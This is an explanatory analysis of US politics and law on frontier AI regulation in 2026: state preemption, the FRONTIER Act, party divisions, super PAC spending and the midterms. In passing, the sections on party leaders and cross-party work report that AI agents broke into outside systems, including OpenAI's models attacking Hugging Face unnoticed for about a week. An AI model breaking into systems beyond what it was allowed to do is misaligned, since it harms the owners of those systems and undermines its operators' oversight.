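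The FTC was supposed to publish a policy statement by March 11, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that it voted on July 1 to seek comments on a draft. The draft relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its reasoning, a state that makes a developer alter a truthful answer is making the developer deceive its customers, so the state law conflicts with the federal ban and is overridden. The draft applies this reasoning to laws like Colorado's. Even if a court accepted the reasoning, it would not help much against SB 53, because a company can publish its safety framework without changing any of its model's answers.

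### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

The Constitution places itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but not executive orders. An agency's regulation can displace state law if a statute gives the agency that power, but the president can't grant it. Four days after Trump signed the order, Butler wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Some supporters of preemption agree. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who wants a national standard, said in May that the authority ultimately belongs to Congress.

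Trump can still have the Justice Department challenge state laws in court, and the order suggests several arguments it could use. One is that existing federal regulations already override state laws. This argument is weak for frontier models because Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements and made his own framework voluntary, which leaves no federal rule for a state's safety plan requirement to conflict with.

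Opponents of state AI laws also argue that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond the state's borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A state AI law that treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike would probably survive a similar challenge.

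The First Amendment gives the federal government its best chance of defeating the state frontier laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of speech. A developer could argue that California is likewise forcing it to speak on a controversial subject. California could answer that a report on whether a model can help make a nerve agent is closer to a product-safety notice than to an opinion. It is uncertain which comparison a judge would prefer, but unlike the FTC's theory, the First Amendment argument applies directly to disclosure laws.

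The government can also attach conditions to grants, but agencies can add only those that Congress allows. The Supreme Court has required conditions to be clear and related to the purpose Congress set for the grant. Trump seems to have expected objections about purpose, since he told the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. The link is thin, because Colorado's rules on hiring software don't stop a rural family from getting a fast connection. A state would probably have a good case, but it might have to go without the money while it sued.

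### What the pressure has achieved

Colorado is the administration's clearest success. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Polis had signed the original with reservations and legislators had already postponed it once. The original law addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so changing it did little for companies that train frontier models.

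In Utah, a White House letter stopped a frontier AI bill. Fiefia's HB 286 had passed a state House committee unanimously. On February 12, 2026, the White House office that deals with state governments wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

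Other states passed AI laws despite the order. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad one after CCIA asked him to veto it, and Illinois passed its frontier bill five months after Trump's order. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. The order has had the most effect in states where politicians already doubted their own law or wanted to stay on good terms with the White House. California, where the largest developers are, fits neither description.

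### The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act

The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said these would include a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The office described the three frontier laws as "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill does not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling".

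Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in July. Section 9(b) of the bill, published as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), says that no state may adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- telling anyone about catastrophic risks, or about how the developer tests for and manages them
- outside audits and verification of that work, including any approval a developer would need before training or releasing a model
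- reporting safety incidents to a government

States could still pass laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. California's law on training data would probably survive, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. But because the clause uses the word "new", California might argue that it doesn't cover a law already in force.

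The narrower clause would do little about the patchwork of state laws that CCIA describes. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on all subjects, and the bill leaves states free to regulate how businesses use AI, so most of Schruers's examples would remain. The clause also may not cover the state action that would affect other states most, which is using an emergency power to halt a dangerous model. Such a power is not clearly a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, and the bill's limit on emergency restrictions binds only federal officials.

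The sponsors gave states a role in enforcing the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compared the June version with the Clean Air Act, which federal and state officials enforce together, and said that having several enforcers would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The July bill keeps most of this arrangement, but a state's case pauses if the federal attorney general sues over the same violations. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end a stricter state case.

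In November, Trahan proposed replacing the clause with floor preemption, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The same day, three other House members, including Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline for a bill that would also let states go further, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office. Their bill is called the SAFE AI Act, as is Senator Warner's.

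### A worked case from Utah

For example, suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and Utah then passes Fiefia's HB 286 as he wrote it in 2026. The bill covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year.

| Duty in Utah's bill | Under the July clause | Under floor preemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety plan | Blocked | Stands where it asks for more than federal law |
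| Report incidents to the state within 15 days | Blocked | Probably blocked, because the federal limit is 72 hours |
| Publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots | Stands, because the clause exempts laws protecting minors | Stands |
| Let whistleblowers sue | Probably stands, because it is outside the three areas | Stands |

The safety plan is harder to compare. The federal bill requires one only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company that earned $600 million a year but had spent $900 million would need a plan only under Utah's law. A company that earned $100 million a year and had spent $2 billion would need one only under the federal bill. Utah's law is more protective for the first company and less protective for the second, so the outcome depends on whether a judge compares whole laws or single duties. Federal health-privacy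 rules, which also let stricter state laws stand, compare them provision by provision. If Congress did the same here, Utah could enforce its requirement against the first company.

Floor preemption would also let states fix mistakes in the federal law. The FRONTIER Act would exempt a well-funded lab with almost no sales from publishing a safety framework, and the July clause would bar states from requiring one. Under a floor, California could require one the next year without waiting for Congress to amend the Act.

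Under a federal floor, CCIA's members would still have to track legislation in every state. How much that costs them depends on how strong the federal rules are. If Congress adopted the best state protections, as Butler suggests, states would have less reason to add their own, and companies would have something close to the single standard Schruers wants. California and New York would probably keep passing stricter laws if Congress set a low floor.

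## How far the dispute follows party lines

Republican legislators in Utah and Democratic ones in California have both resisted Trump's campaign against state AI laws, and the US Senate rejected a freeze on such laws 99 to 1. Even so, party leaders disagree about frontier AI. Trump and the Republican leaders in Congress oppose new duties on developers, while Democrats have proposed most of the bills that would impose them. Republican and Democratic voters differ much less than their leaders do, and some of the sharpest arguments are within each party.

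### What party leaders say

The 2023 order split the parties early. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Trump did. His June 2026 order moved him closer to Biden's idea of testing before release, but he still opposes compulsory rules. On September 13, 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than developers to write rules for AI. Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that he also argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. Trump therefore accepts that government may step in, but he wants the president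 to decide when, without a new statute.

Democrats have generally supported federal oversight since Biden's order but have not agreed on a plan. In December 2025 House Democrats set up a commission to develop AI policy with AI companies and others. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs are now lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on December 1, has not said whether he supports a joint committee of both chambers.

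### Republicans: advisers against populists

David Sacks has spoken for the Republicans closest to the industry. In November 2025 he warned that a "reversal" on AI investment could cause a recession. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, said Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on it represented Big Tech, whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Toscano wanted Trump to hear from child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

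Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon belong to this populist wing. Hawley has worked with Democrats on bills that would require testing and allow lawsuits against companies whose agents hack others, and in September he opened an investigation into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Bannon wants immediate executive action followed by a law. Each wing accuses the other of helping the big AI companies. Sacks thinks the leading labs would capture any regulator, and *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reports that he was still saying so after the November election. Toscano's colleague Daniel Cochrane said that voters had rejected "the alliance of Big AI and Big Government".

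Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, fits neither wing. He voted against certifying the 2020 election result, has been endorsed by Trump several times, and made a fortune in video games. He told a columnist that AI "is not something that needs to be a partisan issue" (Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*). His bill would put duties on developers, which the White House opposes, but it would also limit state laws, which the White House supports. A Republican loyal to Trump can evidently back a frontier law, though it may help if the law also includes something Trump wants.

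### Democrats: audits against a ban

Democrats disagree mainly about whether a developer that passes its safety checks should be free to keep building stronger models. Senator Mark Warner's testing bill, Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill and Scott Wiener's plan would all let companies continue if they follow the rules. Wiener, a California legislator who wrote several of the state's AI laws and won a House seat in November, wants independent verification, fines and whistleblower protection.

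Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar lead the supporters of a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development. Crowell & Moring list others who hold similar views. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving models until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and self-improving AI.

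Supporters of audits and supporters of a ban could still agree on part of a law. El-Sayed's plan and the FRONTIER Act both include mandatory reports of breaches, and Lori Trahan's rewritten version of the act would cover AI that helps build its successors. They would find it harder to agree on a ban, because supporters of audits think a developer can make such work safe enough and supporters of a ban doubt it.

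Some Democrats are closer to the industry than either group. Ritchie Torres of New York introduced a 2025 bill aimed at "unleashing AI innovation", which critics called too friendly to companies. Jimmy Panetta of California has concerns about AI but stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness".

### How voters of each party answer

Republican and Democratic voters give almost the same answers to general questions about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of each party said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and about 10% of each said they were more excited than concerned, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*.

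A Gallup survey that came closer to asking about rules found that 80% of adults thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Many of the 80% must be Republicans. If Republicans and people who lean towards them make up 45% of adults, more than half of them would have agreed even if everyone who did not agree came from that group. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen personal data could have said yes.

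The parties do differ over data centres. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in The Conversation, reports an August 2026 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 adults. In it, 65% opposed building data centres in their own communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between the parties is too large to be chance. The Republican majority is less certain, since the margin of error for a group of about 300 people is between five and six points, but most Republicans were also opposed in the much larger exit poll from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*.

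When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of power and water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Opposition to a data centre is therefore a poor measure of what people think about testing models, and none of these surveys covered federal access to models, audits or licensing. Voters may not have firm views on these details. In June, while Fable 5 was offline, the communications firm Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters how much they had recently heard about AI, and 48% said "a lot".

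### Where the campaign money went

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI rules in 2026. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, so both networks paid for their own advertising and other campaigning, for and against candidates of both parties. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First, led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, wants stronger safeguards. The table's figures come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

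| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; donors who have not been named publicly |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
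| Largest race | About $8 million against Alex Bores in New York | About $15 million for Bores |

The totals depend on what is included. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the $117 million in the table. Part of the difference may be money for other purposes, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

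Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But Anthropic barred its money from going to elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the networks. OpenAI has asked for compulsory federal testing, while its president helped pay for a campaign for lighter rules.

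Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in June. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million across all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. The result was a victory for Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, but it is weak evidence that voters disliked the RAISE Act, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

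Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. The main exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Public First helped elect Wiener in California and, in a swing district, Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Public First also spent more than $1.6 million in March to protect Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina from a progressive challenger. Supporters of stricter AI rules therefore do not always back the more left-wing candidate.

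The advertisements rarely discussed AI, so voters who liked them were not choosing an AI policy. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that messages to Democratic voters often promised resistance to Trump, while the AI groups' messages to Republicans advertised his endorsement.

Leading the Future's spending did not reliably win agreement from the candidates it supported. Byron Donalds, whom it supported for governor of Florida, backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its largest beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. The White House also resented the network for hiring a former aide to Schumer. A person familiar with Trump's thinking called this "a slap in the face", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

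The network could still help stop legislation. Under Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to proceed, so persuading a few senators to withhold theirs is easier than passing a law.

### The November results and the exit poll

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. They also took six governorships from Republicans, which gives them 30. By one count, voters approved 40 of 41 local measures against data centres, though other trackers' totals differ slightly.

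Even if every Democratic senator supported a frontier law, it would need four Republican votes to reach 60. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans, if every member voted and no Democrats defected. Republicans who break with the White House on AI will therefore matter more in a Democratic Congress than the size of the Democratic victory suggests.

In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters said that data centres, or possibly AI and data centres together, were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called the issue a major factor. Crowell & Moring describe the issue as "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes it as data centres alone. NBC also found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Brad Carson called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's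 campaign against regulation.

The 56% is good evidence that politicians can lose votes by seeming too close to the industry. It does not support any particular rule for frontier AI, because it would have counted both voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of losing control of a superintelligent system. Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked, and about nine in ten told CBS News that government corruption was one. When asked for their single most important issue, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. Rising prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party hurt Republicans as well.

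Wiener and El-Sayed both won after promising action on AI, but their plans would treat a developer that passes an audit very differently. Some Republicans tried to change sides without success. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had courted data centres, announced a halt to new permits during the campaign but lost to Gina Hinojosa, who told voters that the halt was a pause in name only.

The August survey provides somewhat better evidence that the issue moved votes. People who opposed local data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the opposition or the voting plan came first. Some people may have turned against data centres because Trump praised them.

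### Work across the parties

Members of both parties have put their names to most of the leading frontier bills.

| Bill | Republicans | Democrats | Approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte | Trahan | Reports, audits and emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nathaniel Moran | Lieu | Shutdown after an incident |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley | Richard Blumenthal | Compulsory federal testing |
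| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley | Chris Murphy | Lawsuits over hacking by agents |
| SAFE AI Act (House outline) | Celeste Maloy | Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer | Federal safety rules that let states go further |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Mike Lawler | Beyer, Jacobs | Public reports on training data and methods |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the main exception, because its two lead sponsors both sit with the Democrats.

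On September 15, ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged their leaders to bring AI safety bills to a vote. They pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to notice its models' attack on Hugging Face. Johnson then cancelled a day of votes, and the House left early for the election recess, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

Moran, Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. The caucus is an informal group and cannot pass bills, but it plans to endorse bipartisan ones and to have developers, experts and officials brief members after serious incidents (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). Whitesides called the choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether" a false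 one. The caucus's members include Casar and Khanna, who support a ban on superintelligence, as well as Obernolte and the industry-friendly Torres.

The AI safety caucus launched with 29 members, 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considered the number of Republicans notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. But fewer than one in twenty House Republicans had joined, compared with about one in ten House Democrats. Three of the eight Republicans represent Utah, where a White House letter stopped a state bill on frontier AI in February.

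### What best predicts a politician's position

Judging roughly from the known cases, party is the best first guide to whether a member of Congress will support binding rules, but only a moderately good one. Democrats were more than twice as likely to join the caucus, and Republican leaders have followed Trump. Party is a much weaker guide to how strict a politician wants the rules to be. A proper test would compare every member's co-sponsorships with party, general voting record and campaign support from industry groups.

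Position on the left-right scale does not predict well how strictly someone wants AI regulated, since Sanders and Bannon both want tougher rules than Obernolte or Torres. Distrust of large technology companies is a better predictor. This ideological difference exists within both parties, separating Hawley from Sacks among Republicans and Casar from Torres among Democrats.

Closeness to the industry is the weakest of the three predictors, partly because the industry is divided, with Anthropic and Brockman funding opposing sides. Having worked in the industry doesn't determine a politician's view either, since Bores used to work for the software company Palantir, and Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's frontier bill, used to work for Google. Campaign spending is also hard to interpret, because Leading the Future chose candidates it expected to agree with, and they might have voted its way without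 its money.

### Whether views of executive power change with the president

In 2023, complaints that Biden was making AI policy without Congress came mainly from the right. In 2026, Democrats have made a similar complaint about Trump. This shift looks partisan, but the two presidents also acted differently, since Biden published his thresholds and Trump's officials kept theirs secret.

People who judged both presidents give a better idea of how much party matters. Adam Thierer objected to both orders for much the same reasons, and Warner welcomed the idea of testing before release from both presidents. Sacks's position depended more clearly on trust in Trump, whom he relied on to prevent an "FDA for AI". By September 2026 Trump was offering his own judgement as the safeguard.

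Some Democrats are also willing to strengthen an administration they oppose. Lieu's and Trahan's bills would both give Trump's officials emergency powers, subject to set procedures and court review. The sponsors therefore seem to object more to unlimited discretion than to a Republican using federal power. Many voters share part of this concern. About seven in ten told the AP Voter Poll that Congress was doing too little to check the president, though the question was not about AI (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*).

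Just Security traces the methods behind Trump's June order to earlier administrations, including Biden's, which used export controls to shape the chip market. A Democrat who wins in 2028 will inherit those methods and the precedent of the Fable 5 letter. Republicans who accepted Commerce's action in June would then have to decide whether to accept the same action under a Democratic president.
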